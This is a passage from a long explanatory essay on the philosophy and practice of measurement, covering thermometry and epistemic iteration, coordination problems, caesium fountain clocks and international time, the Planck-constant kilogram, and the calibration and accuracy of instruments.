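Absolute temperature had an exact definition but could not be measured directly, since nobody can build an ideal engine. Thomson and James Joule found a way to measure it indirectly. In theory, an ideal gas, whose volume at constant pressure is proportional to absolute temperature, keeps its temperature when forced slowly through a porous plug. Real air cools slightly, and from the amount of cooling they could calculate how far air departs from the ideal, and so how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. Between 0 and 100 °C, the corrections were a few hundredths of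 a degree.

They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, whose scale was itself in question, but this did little harm. Suppose air cools by 0.25 degrees and the thermometer's degrees are 1% too large in that region. The error in the cooling is then 0.0025 degrees, and the error in the correction is small in proportion. Someone could then correct the thermometer and repeat the calculation, and the second round would change even less than the first.

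### Why the circle need not be vicious

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) explains that people build each stage of knowledge on the one before to better achieve some aim of inquiry, such as consistency or precision. Thermometry started from the feeling of hot and cold. People noticed that fluids expand roughly when things feel warmer, and made thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numbered scale. They then relied on the thermoscope when it disagreed with sensation. For example, a deep cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the reverse. People had come to trust the thermoscope because it agreed with sensation, and they could still trust it when it corrected some sensations. Numbered thermometers corrected thermoscopes in the same way, and the absolute scale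 corrected air thermometers.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher sceptical about unobservable things, reaches a similar view. He points out that before anyone had built a thermometer, people asking whether a fluid expands evenly had "no thermometer to settle that question". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the circle looks harmless both in hindsight and from within the period. Using present physics, we can say what the early instruments responded to and how far off they were. Experimenters at the time already had instruments and beliefs, and they had reasons for each change they made. The circle seems vicious only if we demand a first step that presupposes nothing.

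This explains how Regnault could be justified in what he did. It doesn't show whether his successors got closer to the truth, and Chang denies that scientific progress can mean that. Isaac thinks Chang gives up too much. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin worked out Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, from the jiggling of grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurements of the electron's charge gave a similar value for the constant. Perrin used the jiggling as evidence, while in Millikan's experiment it was, if anything, a source of interference. Both men assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption. But neither assumed the constant's value, and Isaac takes the agreement to show that the value is a fact about the world rather than a product of either method. That seems a fair reply where independent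 methods exist, but the thermometers in the table above all relied on expansion, and for a long time thermometry had few other methods.

Thalos (2023) gives a different reply in *The Logic of Measurement*, arguing that philosophers have treated two questions as one. The first is whether a quantity such as temperature can be measured on a certain type of scale, and the second is whether a particular room is at 21 °C. Answering the second may require theories of heat, but Thalos argues that the first requires only the mathematical theory of measurement and some suitable empirical operations. This works well for length, because laying rods end to end is a fairly obvious candidate for such an operation. But the history of temperature described above is largely a search for an operation that shows when two intervals are equal, and De Luc, Laplace and Thomson all used theories of heat in that search.

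### Two instruments disagree: error or different quantities?

When one thermometer reads 50 and another reads 44 in the same bath, either at least one reading is inaccurate or the instruments are measuring different quantities. In 2019 Tal argued that no possible evidence is enough on its own to show which explanation is correct.

The reason is systematic error. If both instruments measure the same temperature T, their readings are T + s₁ and T + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the systematic errors. From the readings we can work out only the difference between the errors, s₁ − s₂ = 6. The errors could be 6 and 0, 0 and −6, or 3 and −3. They could also both be zero, if the second instrument is measuring a different quantity whose value is 44. More readings will give a more precise difference, but they won't show how much of it comes from each instrument. Agreement between the instruments wouldn't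 settle the matter either, because their errors can happen to match.

Jalloh sets out the three conditions that Tal thinks are jointly sufficient for calibrating one procedure against another:

- Scientists model both procedures as measuring the same quantity.
- They correct each procedure's outcomes for the systematic errors that its model describes.
- The corrected outcomes agree, within the uncertainties that the models allow.

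Scientists cannot establish the common quantity, the corrections or the agreement before the other two. They have no reason to call the 6 degrees an error and correct it unless they assume a common quantity, and they cannot test agreement fairly until they have made the corrections. But they would not assume a common quantity if the readings showed no relation at all. Tal concludes that scientists have to judge the assumption, the corrections and the resulting agreement together, along with the rest of what they believe about the quantity. They also have a standing preference, which he describes as an ideal, "to keep quantity concepts unified and background theories simple".

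Jalloh mentions two familiar instruments that can illustrate this, though the numbers here are invented. A thermometer under a patient's tongue shows 37.0 °C, while an infrared thermometer, which detects radiation from the skin, shows 34.5 °C at her forehead. A nurse might conclude that the infrared device reads 2.5 degrees too low, or that it correctly measures the patient's skin temperature. Both conclusions fit the readings. Some infrared thermometers have a switch between "surface" and "body" settings, so the same sensor in the same state can support claims about two measurands.

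Suppose that the manufacturer wants the device to measure internal temperature. Its engineers try it on many people and find that it reads 2.5 degrees below an oral thermometer in a warm room and 4 degrees below in a cold one. Skin loses more heat to cold air, so they add a correction for room temperature. If the corrected values stay within 0.3 degrees of the oral thermometer, the assumption that both instruments measure the same quantity has been useful. But when a fever is rising, the body reduces blood flow to the skin, so the forehead can cool while the inside warms up. A correction for room temperature can't account for this. The engineers could widen the stated uncertainty to 2 degrees so that the two instruments agree within it, but the device would no longer distinguish a fever from good health. It would then be more sensible to say that the device measures skin temperature, from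 which one can sometimes guess internal temperature.

Treating skin and core readings as measurements of different quantities requires little change in theory, because physiologists already believe that skin and core have different temperatures. Doing the same for mercury and alcohol thermometers would mean stating every law about heat twice for no gain. Whenever mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44, in any bath, so one table of corrections converts every reading. Both choices are fairly clear to anyone who accepts some ordinary physics and physiology. This is consistent with Tal's argument, which is that the readings would not have made the choices clear without that background knowledge.

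Jalloh thinks Tal concedes too much in treating the common quantity as an assumption. The problem again arises when a scale is extended. Two pressure gauges may agree where their ranges overlap, but one may develop an error at higher pressures, where there is nothing to compare it with. Jalloh proposes a check from dimensional analysis. Two procedures can measure the same quantity only if the quantities in their models have the same dimension, such as mass or force per area, and this can often be established without relying on a detailed model of either instrument. His main example is the high-pressure research of Bridgman, who spent much of his career extending the pressure scale despite his views on operations. However, the check can only rule out a common quantity, because different quantities, such as skin temperature and core temperature, can have the same dimension.

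### The shape of the earth and the contents of the mind

Miguel Ohnesorge, a philosopher of science, argues that some coordination problems are harder than others, using the example of the earth's ellipticity, the fraction by which the planet is flattened at the poles. The equatorial radius is about 21 km longer than the polar one, or roughly 1 part in 298. Eighteenth-century surveyors could estimate the ellipticity by comparing the length of a degree of latitude in different places. A degree is about 111.7 km long near the poles and 110.6 km near the equator. The surveyors found their latitude from the stars and a plumb line, but a mountain or a mass of dense rock pulls a plumb line sideways.

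Ohnesorge thinks the severity of a coordination problem depends on how well scientists can predict the disturbances to a measurement or manipulate them in experiments. Regnault could change the glass and observe the effect, but geodesists could not vary the effect of the Andes on a plumb line. Where such control is poor, he thinks scientists can still make progress through "operational pluralism", which means adding operations that rely on different physical signs. For example, geodesists also timed pendulums, which swing faster where gravity is stronger, and gravity varies with latitude in a way that depends on the earth's shape. Rock affects a pendulum and a plumb line differently, so geodesists could learn something about the disturbances from a mismatch between the methods.

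Ohnesorge also argues that early geodesists managed this without agreeing on a general theory of the earth's figure, and he thinks this counts against accounts, including Tal's, that give shared theory a large role. But the geodesists did share much geometry and mechanics, so I think the case is evidence about how much theory measurement needs, and what kind, more than evidence that it needs none.

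Psychologists have less control still. They infer quantities such as memory strength from measures such as test scores, but they cannot determine the function that connects the two from data alone. In *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, the psychologist Kellen (2021) compares psychology with thermometry and argues that psychologists' failure to acknowledge this coordination problem is one reason for the field's slow progress.

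Suppose that after a week one group's score on a memory test falls from 90% to 80% correct, and another's falls from 60% to 50%. If memory strength is proportional to the score, both groups forgot the same amount. It is equally reasonable to assume that memory strength is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. In that case the first group lost ln 9 − ln 4, or 0.81, and the second lost ln 1.5 − ln 1, or 0.41, so the first group forgot twice as much. A claim such as "good learners forget no faster than poor ones" can therefore depend on an unstated assumption about how test scores relate to memory strength.

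Psychology may still be able to develop quantitative measures. Thermometry began with thermoscopes, which could only rank temperatures, and Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, asks whether happiness surveys and depression scales could develop in the same way. He thinks the most serious reason for pessimism is that happiness and depression may not be quantities, as Michell warned. If they are not, no improvement in questionnaires will give them a quantitative scale like the one that Regnault and Thomson's work gave temperature.

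## How do the second and the kilogram become working standards?

The second is defined by an idealised atom, much as Thomson defined absolute temperature by an ideal engine that nobody can build. One second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation that makes a caesium-133 atom switch between the two hyperfine energy levels of its ground state. The atom in the definition is at rest at absolute zero, with no magnetic field and no other atoms nearby. No laboratory has such an atom, so laboratories use clocks that satisfy the definition approximately, called realisations. Physicists correct these clocks by working out how an undisturbed atom would have behaved.

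The number that defines the second, 9,192,631,770, came from a measurement. Until 1960 a second was 1/86,400 of an average day, but the earth's rotation is uneven. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes this to the Moon's gravity and to movements of the earth's outer shell. Astronomers switched to defining the second as a fraction of the year 1900. In the late 1950s, physicists in Britain and the United States compared a caesium clock with observations of the Moon for about three years, and found that one of the astronomers' seconds contained 9,192,631,770 periods of the caesium radiation, give or take 20. In 1967 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the treaty body that decides on units, adopted the figure as exact, so no later measurement could show that it was wrong.

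### Correcting a fountain clock

The best caesium clocks are fountains. Lasers cool a small cloud of caesium atoms to about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero and toss it upwards. The cloud rises through a metal cavity filled with microwaves, then falls back through it. A detector counts how many atoms have changed state, which is almost all of them if the microwaves have the right frequency. The electronics keep adjusting the microwaves towards the frequency at which the most atoms change state. In this apparatus, that frequency is slightly different from the one in the definition.

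A NIST report on a summer 2013 run of its fountain clock NIST-F2 lists the differences in parts in 10¹⁵. An error of one part in 10¹⁵ adds up to about 0.09 nanoseconds a day.

Gravity makes NIST-F2 run fast by 179.87 parts in 10^15, with an uncertainty of 0.02. According to general relativity, clocks run faster higher up, by about 0.1 parts in 10^15 per metre, and the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, is roughly 1,650 m above sea level. The uncertainty corresponds to about 20 cm of height. Because the definition does not mention altitude, international timekeepers have to choose a reference level. They use the geoid, a surface close to average sea level. *Caesium Seconds* (2020), a course blog that follows Tal on this point, therefore calls the second "terrestrial".

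The magnetic field has a larger effect, 286.06 parts, with an uncertainty of 0.03. Physicists apply a weak field on purpose because it separates the two states they want from others with nearly the same energy. The shift grows with the square of the field, so they need to know the field to about one part in 20,000. They measure it with the atoms themselves, using other pairs of states that respond much more strongly to it.

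Thermal radiation from the walls lowers the frequency. At 300 K (27 °C) the shift is about −17 parts, and it grows roughly with the fourth power of absolute temperature. *Accuracy Evaluation of NIST-F2* (Donley, Levi and colleagues, 2013) describes using liquid nitrogen to hold the region where the atoms fly at 80 K. Since (300/80)⁴ is about 200, the shift should fall to about −0.09, and NIST's report lists −0.08. The cooling reduced the uncertainty from this source more than fiftyfold.

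A small correction can be less certain than a large one. The correction for microwave power is only 0.14 parts, but its uncertainty is 0.13. If we combine the uncertainties above with three smaller ones that the report lists for the microwaves, we get about 0.15 parts. Without corrections, gravity and magnetism would make the clock wrong by 40 nanoseconds a day. An error of 0.15 parts would take about 200 million years to add up to a second.

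Collisions need a different method. When atoms in the cloud collide, their frequency shifts roughly in proportion to the density of the cloud. Nobody can run a fountain with no atoms in it, so physicists run it at two densities and extrapolate. Suppose a fountain differs from a steady reference clock by 3 units at density n and by 5 units at density 2n. If the relation is a straight line,

offset = a + b × density,

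then a + bn = 3 and a + 2bn = 5. Subtracting gives bn = 2, so a = 1. At density n, collisions account for 2 of the 3 units, and a cloud of zero density would have an offset of 1 unit.

This correction increases the random uncertainty. The answer is twice the first offset minus the second, so if each has an independent random uncertainty of 0.1, the answer has an uncertainty of √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. The answer also depends on the densities. If the denser cloud really had a density of 1.9n, the offset at zero density would be 0.78. Nobody can check directly that the line stays straight down to zero density.

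Physicists sometimes disagree about whether an uncertainty budget has treated an effect correctly. In *Comment on "First accuracy evaluation of NIST-F2"*, Gibble (2015) argued that the NIST evaluation had mishandled microwave lensing, in which the microwaves slightly bend the atoms' paths and so affect which atoms reach the detector. According to Gibble, the resulting frequency shift generally does not vanish as the microwave field approaches zero, and the evaluation had missed a significant offset. Running the same clock for longer would not have settled the dispute, which was about how to model the clock.

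### Putting hundreds of clocks together

Many fountains run only part of the time, so international time relies on more than 400 other atomic clocks that run continuously in national laboratories. No two of these clocks tick at exactly the same rate, so the laboratories compare them by satellite and send the results to the BIPM, which calculates a weighted average.

In a simplified example with two clocks, the BIPM expects from past behaviour that clock A will gain 5 nanoseconds a day and clock B will lose 3, so after five days A should be 40 nanoseconds ahead of B. The comparison shows that it is 43 ahead. As with the two thermometers in the previous section, the readings alone don't show which clock caused the extra 3 nanoseconds. The BIPM requires the unexpected deviations, each multiplied by its clock's weight, to add up to zero. If A has a weight of 2/3 and B has 1/3, A's deviation is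 +1 nanosecond and B's is −2. With equal weights, they would be +1.5 and −1.5.

The BIPM gives more weight to clocks whose past behaviour was easier to predict. It judges each clock against an average that includes that clock, so a clock with a very large weight would pull the average towards itself and look even more predictable. The BIPM therefore caps the weight of any single clock. It also subtracts each clock's expected gain or loss so that the average does not jump when a clock joins or leaves.

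The average is steady, but its seconds may be slightly too long or too short. The BIPM checks their length against the best realisations of the second and adjusts the average's rate in small steps to produce International Atomic Time (TAI). Beattie (2020) reports that caesium fountains dominate this steering, although typically only a few report at any time. Parker (2012), in *The uncertainty in the realization and dissemination of the SI second*, estimated that the primary standards, the continuously running clocks and the links between laboratories contributed about equally to the uncertainty, at a few parts in 10¹⁶ over several weeks.

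Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, runs at the same rate as TAI, but since 1972 timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep it within 0.9 seconds of time based on the earth's rotation. On 15 October 2026 the CGPM decided to end this practice from 20 May 2027 and to allow a difference of up to an hour (罗, 2026, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, Xinhua news agency). One reason was that recent changes in the earth's rotation had raised the prospect of the first negative leap second, which could disrupt infrastructure. The decision does not change the length of the second.

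The BIPM publishes its results afterwards, so nobody can read the final UTC off a clock in real time. Laboratories broadcast their own approximations and later learn how far off they were. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) reports that the CGPM also passed a resolution at the same meeting on a reference time scale for the Moon and its link to UTC. Gravity is weaker on the Moon, and a clock on its surface gains about 56 microseconds a day on one at sea level on Earth.

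### Can the standard second be inaccurate?

NIST gives standard clocks an uncertainty. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the standard metre in Paris was the one thing of which one could say neither that it was a metre long nor that it was not. If the same applied to time, giving a standard clock an uncertainty would make no sense. *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (Tal, 2011) sets out to explain why it does make sense.

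"The standard" can mean either the second as defined, which is exact, or a clock that realizes it, such as a fountain, whose second may be too long or too short. Physicists have no ideal atom to compare a fountain with, so they can't measure its error directly. Tal thinks the stated uncertainties are adequate if they come from suitable models of each clock and if clocks of sufficiently different kinds agree within them. For example, if two fountains each have an uncertainty of 0.15 parts, the uncertainty of the difference is about 0.21, so a difference of 0.3 is unremarkable. A difference of 2 would mean that physicists had overlooked something in at least one of them.

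Tal also makes the stronger claim that the definition does not completely fix what "second" refers to, and that idealised models help to fix it. The history of the thermal correction gives this some support. The 1967 definition did not mention temperature, and for decades physicists did not correct caesium clocks for thermal radiation. Physicists discovered how this radiation affects caesium, but the committee that supervises the BIPM had to say whether the effect counted as an error. In 1997 it confirmed that the definition refers to an atom at 0 K. Under that reading, an uncorrected clock at room temperature runs slow by about 1.5 nanoseconds a day.

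*Making Time* (Tal, 2016) asks why standard time is so stable. Conventionalists would credit an agreement among timekeepers about which clocks tick evenly, but an agreement can't change how the clocks run. The BIPM could declare any one clock perfect, and the others would still drift relative to it in ways that no table of corrections could predict. If caesium atoms had responded differently from one week to the next, no way of weighting the clocks would have produced a useful scale.

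Timekeepers also rely partly on their own choices when they judge which clocks tick evenly. They have to choose the weights, the cap and the reference level, and could reasonably have chosen differently. Sociologists of science have emphasised these choices, along with the work of persuading laboratories to follow the same procedures.

Tal himself argues that standardising a quantity means making rules for applying its concept to a set of exemplary devices. Metrologists adjust their models and statistical rules to make the clocks consistent, and where the clocks still disagree, they adjust the clocks themselves. They have some freedom in choosing the rules, but they cannot choose how much disagreement will remain. This explains why corrections that look ad hoc, and inferences that look circular, can still produce knowledge about clocks.

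A realist can accept nearly all of this but reject the claim about reference. If undisturbed caesium atoms have a definite frequency, the definition picks out a definite duration, and Tal has described how people find out what it is. Isaac's argument about Avogadro's constant in the previous section suggests this response. On this view, the committee removed an ambiguity in 1997, and the facts about caesium then determined the length of the second. This seems at least as natural as Tal's reading, and physicists would correct their clocks the same way under either. Jalloh's objection to Tal is hard to press here, because every clock's model gives its output the dimension of time, so a dimensional check cannot tell a faulty clock from a good one.

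The realist's reply depends on the unperturbed caesium atom in the definition of the second, which no laboratory has. Tal later found a similar gap between the outcomes doctors want to predict and those in hospital records.

### A kilogram without a lump of metal

From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. The cylinder seemed to satisfy its definition perfectly, which was the situation Wittgenstein had in mind. But dirt collects on metal, so in 1989 metrologists specified that the kilogram was the cylinder's mass just after cleaning by a prescribed method. Over about a century, most of the official copies gained around 50 micrograms relative to the original. By definition the copies had become heavier, although the original might equally well have lost material.

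A definition of the kilogram based on the Planck constant, h, took effect on 20 May 2019. This constant relates a photon's energy to its frequency, and the CGPM fixed it at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kg·m²/s, and other definitions already fix the metre and the second, so fixing h also fixes the kilogram and makes it depend on the caesium second.

To realise the kilogram, a laboratory has to link h to something it can put on a scale. One way is a Kibble balance, formerly called a watt balance, which works in two steps:

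- A current I flows through a coil in a magnetic field, and the operator adjusts it until the force on the coil balances the weight of an object. Then mg = BLI, where m is the object's mass, g the local strength of gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire.
- The operator moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage U that this produces, so that U = BLv.

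B and L are hard to measure accurately, but combining the two equations removes them and gives m = UI/(gv). Quantum effects in superconductors and semiconductors let physicists express the product UI as h multiplied by frequencies and known numbers. They still have to measure gravity at the object's position and align the coil, and each step adds to the uncertainty.

The other method is to count atoms. Physicists make a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28, measure its volume and the spacing of its atoms, and calculate how many atoms it contains. They multiply this number by the mass of one atom, which other experiments relate to h, and correct for the oxide on the surface. The two methods have very different weaknesses, so agreement between them is good evidence that both are right. Richard and Ullrich's *Joint CCM and CCU roadmap* listed getting consistent results from silicon spheres and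 watt balances as one of the steps before the redefinition.

Since then, the best realisations of the kilogram have not always agreed as closely as their stated uncertainties would suggest, so since 2021 national laboratories have based their kilogram on an agreed average of the results. Most everyday weighing still relies on metal weights, which laboratories calibrate against other metal weights.

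### Replacing caesium

The second may be the next unit to be redefined. Optical clocks use atoms that respond to visible or nearby light, at frequencies tens of thousands of times higher than caesium's. The best have stated uncertainties near one part in 10¹⁸, about a hundred times smaller than those of caesium fountains. But nobody can state an optical frequency in hertz more accurately than fountains realise the second. Physicists can compare two optical clocks more precisely by reporting the ratio of their frequencies, which needs no unit.

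CCTF (2025), a recommendation from the Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency, describes what is still missing for a new definition of the second. Experts have not agreed on whether to use one kind of atom or several, or on which. If they combined several, the definition would fix an average of their frequencies, and no single atom would have an exact frequency by definition. Laboratories had also not yet compared optical clocks of the same type with an uncertainty below 5 parts in 10¹⁸, which is the frequency shift caused by a height difference of about 5 cm. And optical clocks were not yet contributing regularly to TAI at the required accuracy. *Fulfillment for the Redefinition of the SI Second* (Weyers) lists eight criteria that metrologists must meet before changing the definition, and six others on which they need only make reasonable progress.

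The committee also noted inconsistencies in some comparisons of optical clocks and recommended that laboratories understand and remove them. It thus treated the discrepancies as errors in the clocks or their models, rather than as evidence that clocks based on different atoms measure different kinds of time. Tal described this preference for unified quantities, although here well-tested physics also supports it.

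If the past is a guide, the choice will not be purely technical. *Redefinition of the Second*, the programme of a conference session in April 2026, summarises research by Gaëtano Mileti of the University of Neuchâtel on how caesium came to define the second in 1967. Clock comparisons showed that the technology was mature, but the decision also depended on negotiations between institutions and on wider strategic concerns.

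The same programme sets 2030 as the target for a new definition, if experts agree on an option and meet all the mandatory criteria. The CIPM, the committee that supervises the BIPM, included a resolution on the future definition of the second among the drafts it sent out for the October 2026 meeting of the CGPM, and 罗 reports that delegates discussed the subject. For now, caesium still defines the second. The consultative committee wants laboratories to keep their fountains running at least until the change, and for as long afterwards as they are needed for TAI.

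## What does calibration establish when the true value is unknown?

Physicists calculate the errors of a caesium fountain clock one effect at a time because they have no better clock to compare it with. Most instruments are easier to check. A machinist who doubts her caliper, a sliding gauge with two jaws and a scale, can measure gauge blocks, which are pieces of steel whose lengths a laboratory has already determined. But what she learns from the blocks has to carry over to the objects she needs the caliper for, such as a rod that nobody has measured in advance and whose true length she will never know exactly.

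Theorists of measurement said little about calibration until fairly recently. According to Tal, writers from Campbell to Suppes concentrated on scales and also neglected accuracy, error and uncertainty. In *Calibration*, Tal (2017) argues that calibrating an instrument means modelling a measurement process, which involves building a theoretical and statistical model of it, deriving predictions from the model, and testing them.

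### From blocks to readings and back

Tal separates two inferences in calibration and uses a caliper to illustrate them. The numbers here are invented. Forward calibration goes from known lengths to the readings they produce. Suppose a block of 10.000 mm gives an average reading of 10.02 and a block of 50.000 mm gives 50.06. If the caliper's response is a straight line,

reading = a + b × length,

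then a + 10b = 10.02 and a + 50b = 50.06. Subtracting gives 40b = 40.04, so b = 1.001 and a = 0.01. Perhaps there is a speck of dirt on one jaw, and the marks on the scale are slightly too close together. The machinist can use the equation without knowing the cause.

Backward calibration goes from a new reading to a length. She closes the jaws on a rod, reads 30.04, and solves the equation to get (30.04 − 0.01)/1.001 = 30.000 mm. If the rod were 30.040 mm long, the caliper should have shown 30.08. So 30.000 mm is the length that best predicts the reading she got. For Tal, a measurement outcome is the value, or range of values, with which the models of the process predict best and fit together best. Statisticians have a similar idea. NIST's *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, a page of a statistics handbook, notes that some authors call calibration "inverse prediction". The official definition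 of calibration, which Quality Magazine quotes, also has two steps, where the first goes from standards to indications and the second uses this relation.

The backward step, from reading to value, can fail even when the forward step, from value to reading, succeeds. Water is densest near 4 °C, so the column in a water thermometer stands at about the same height at 2 °C and at 6 °C. Someone with a perfect table of heights for every temperature still could not tell from the height alone whether the water was at 2 °C or 6 °C.

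The straight line is also an assumption, and testing it takes a third block, because a straight line passes through any two points. The equation predicts a reading of 30.04 for a block of 30.000 mm. If the machinist gets 30.08 instead, she might clean the jaws and start again, or replace the line with a curve. In Tal's account, people keep adjusting both the model and the apparatus in this way until the predictions are good enough.

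None of this requires adjusting the caliper. As Levene, in *Calibration in machine learning*, explains, metrologists regard a device as calibrated once someone has compared it with a standard and documented the result. A caliper that reads 0.04 mm too high can therefore be calibrated. (In machine learning the word usually has another meaning, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

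### One reading, several lengths

The equation describes only the caliper. A full model of the process also covers the object, the surroundings and the person using the caliper, and changing any of these parts can change the outcome. Suppose again that the caliper shows 30.04 and the machinist wants the object's length at 20 °C with nothing pressing on it.

| What she assumes | Length she should report |
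|---|---|
| The caliper reads correctly | 30.040 mm |
| The calibration equation holds, and the object and caliper are both at 20 °C | 30.000 mm |
| The equation holds, but the object is aluminium, fresh from the lathe and 20 °C warmer than the caliper | 29.986 mm |
| The equation holds, but the object is rubber and her grip squeezes it by 0.3 mm | 30.300 mm |

She can't tell from the display which row is right. To choose, she has to know something about metals, rubber and her own hands. Her choice isn't arbitrary, though, because each row has further consequences. If the object is warm aluminium, the average reading should fall by about 0.014 mm as it cools. If it is rubber, the reading should rise when she loosens her grip.

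A calibration holds for a particular use of an instrument. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a micrometer, a gauge that closes on an object with a screw. Checking it against flat gauge blocks does not calibrate it for measuring balls. A block touches the whole of each contact face, but a ball touches only a small spot, so measuring a ball depends on whether the faces are flat and parallel, which the check with blocks does not establish.

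In another of their examples, three people measure the diameter of a drilled hole that is slightly oval, say 20.01 mm across one way and 19.99 mm the other. A micrometer gives the distance between two opposite points, which could be anything from 19.99 to 20.01 mm. A coordinate measuring machine touches many points and fits a circle to them, which gives 20.00 mm. The largest plug that fits in the hole has a diameter of 19.99 mm. Better instruments won't make these numbers agree, because "the diameter" of an oval hole could mean any of the three. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty, and the remedy is to specify more exactly what is to be measured.

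### How sure should she be of 30.000?

Metrologists have a standard rule for working out how uncertainties in the inputs to a calculation affect the result. If the result is f(x₁, x₂, …), and the errors in the inputs are small and independent, then

u² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² uᵢ²

Here uᵢ is the uncertainty of input xᵢ, expressed as a standard deviation, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is how much the result changes per unit change in that input. The rule uses the same sum of squares as the living-room thermometer example, but first converts each uncertainty into the units of the result.

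For a steel rod measured with a steel caliper, a fuller version of the backward equation might be

length = (reading − 0.01)/1.001 + r − 0.000345t

where r is an error that the two blocks share, because the same laboratory measured both, and t is how much warmer the rod is than the caliper. Steel grows by about 11.5 millionths of its length per degree, which for 30 mm is 0.000345 mm. (If the rod and the caliper warm up together they expand together, so only the difference in temperature matters.) The machinist's best guess for both r and t is zero, but she isn't certain of either.

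| Input | Its uncertainty | Change in length per unit | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, which varies with the force of her grip | 0.01 mm | 0.999 | 0.01 mm |
| Error in the blocks | 0.002 mm | 1 | 0.002 mm |
| Temperature difference | 2 °C | 0.000345 mm per °C | 0.0007 mm |

The squares are 0.0001, 0.000004 and about 0.0000005. They add up to 0.0001045, and the square root is about 0.010 mm. Doubling this, as is usual, gives 30.00 ± 0.02 mm for the rod.

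Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the reading, so buying better blocks would barely reduce it. Taking 25 readings would help more, since their average has a fifth of the uncertainty of a single reading, or 0.002 mm. The total would then fall to about 0.003 mm. Averaging more readings could never bring the total below 0.002 mm, because the error in the blocks is the same every time.

The rule also fails if the errors are not independent. Machinists can press two gauge blocks together so firmly that they stick and act as one longer block. If each block's length is uncertain by 0.002 mm and the errors are independent, the combined length is uncertain by about 0.0028 mm. If the errors are the same because both come from one faulty comparison, the combined uncertainty is 0.004 mm.

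The table is an example of an uncertainty budget. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, follows Tal in calling budgeting a model-based activity. A budget includes only effects that someone has thought of. An unnoticed burr on one end of the rod contributes nothing to the 0.010 mm, although it may add ten times that much to the caliper reading.

### The chain back to the metre

The machinist's result also depends on the laboratory that measured her blocks. The laboratory may have compared them with better blocks that a national institute measured with a laser. The metre is now defined as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so the institute can calculate the laser's wavelength from its frequency, which it can compare with an atomic clock. Metrologists call a result traceable if it has a stated uncertainty and an unbroken chain of comparisons like this links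 it to a reference, usually a unit of the International System.

Uncertainty grows down the calibration chain. Phillips and colleagues explain that NIST's gauge-block calibrations are valid only at exactly 20 °C. No laboratory can hold a block at that temperature exactly, so everyone who uses one as a reference must add an allowance for the difference to the uncertainty they inherited. In practice, the total is usually small compared with the possible error of the instrument being calibrated. MSC Direct's *Caliper Calibration*, a tool supplier's page, takes an example from an American engineering standard in which the block is within 0.0004 mm of its stated length, while the caliper may be wrong by up to 0.02 mm.

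An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine describes calibration as relating an instrument's local indications to public values of a quantity. A factory in another country that has to drill a hole for a rod can't use the mark 30.04 on someone else's caliper, but it can use a length of 30.00 ± 0.02 mm, provided that its own instruments trace back to the same metre. Traceability doesn't guarantee that anyone used the instrument sensibly. For example, a fully traceable caliper can still squeeze a rubber rod and give too small a length.

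The instruments at the top of the calibration chain have no better standard above them. Tal concludes that standards are useful for calibration, mostly for keeping large networks of instruments consistent, but not strictly necessary. The caliper's equation treats the caliper as a black box, relating what goes in to what comes out. Tal calls the alternative a white-box model, which *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (Venner, 2022) summarises as breaking the measurement process into modules. The physicists who corrected NIST-F2 for gravity, magnetism and thermal radiation used this approach. The machinist could do the same by inspecting the spacing of the marks under a microscope and measuring how far the jaws bend, although the microscope would need calibrating too.

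### What "accurate" can mean

Many textbooks explain accuracy with arrows shot at a target. The arrows are accurate if they land near the bullseye and precise if they land near each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the error-based conception, because it defines accuracy by how far a result is from the true value. But in most measurements the true value is unknown. The person measuring is like an archer who can see her arrows but not the target, and who has to judge from their positions how far off she is.

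On the uncertainty-based conception, a result is accurate to the extent that the values one can reasonably attribute to the quantity, given the evidence and existing knowledge, lie close together. Doiron and Stoup (1997) take this view in *Uncertainty and Dimensional Calibrations*, where they write that an uncertainty statement should above all tell the reader how sure the writer is that the answer lies in a certain range. Poor precision, meaning scatter in the readings, is then one of several sources of inaccuracy, along with imperfect corrections and vague definitions.

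Tal found that scientists use "accuracy" in five senses. In the first four, it means closeness, but between different things. The examples in this table are invented.

| Sense | What has to be close | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | The result and the true value | 30.000 mm and the rod's true length, which nobody knows |
| Epistemic | The values one can reasonably attribute to the quantity | Everything from 29.98 to 30.02 mm |
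| Operational | The result and a value from a standard | A block of 30.000 mm gives a corrected result of 30.003 mm |
| Comparative | Results from different instruments or conditions | The caliper gives 30.000 mm and a micrometer 30.008 mm |
| Pragmatic | Whatever the purpose requires, in any of the other senses | The rod has to fit a hole with 0.1 mm to spare |

The machinist can check operational and comparative accuracy directly, but she can't check metaphysical accuracy at all. Strictly speaking, calibration therefore establishes epistemic accuracy, meaning a range of lengths that it is reasonable to believe for this kind of object under these conditions. Her comparisons with blocks and other instruments are the evidence for that range.

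People move between the senses of accuracy without noticing, most easily from operational to metaphysical accuracy. Someone who measures a 30.000 mm block with a caliper and says the caliper's error is 0.003 mm is treating the block's stated length as its true length. That is good enough for most purposes, but the laboratory that measured the block could infer its length only from its own readings and its own model.

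### The coherence requirement

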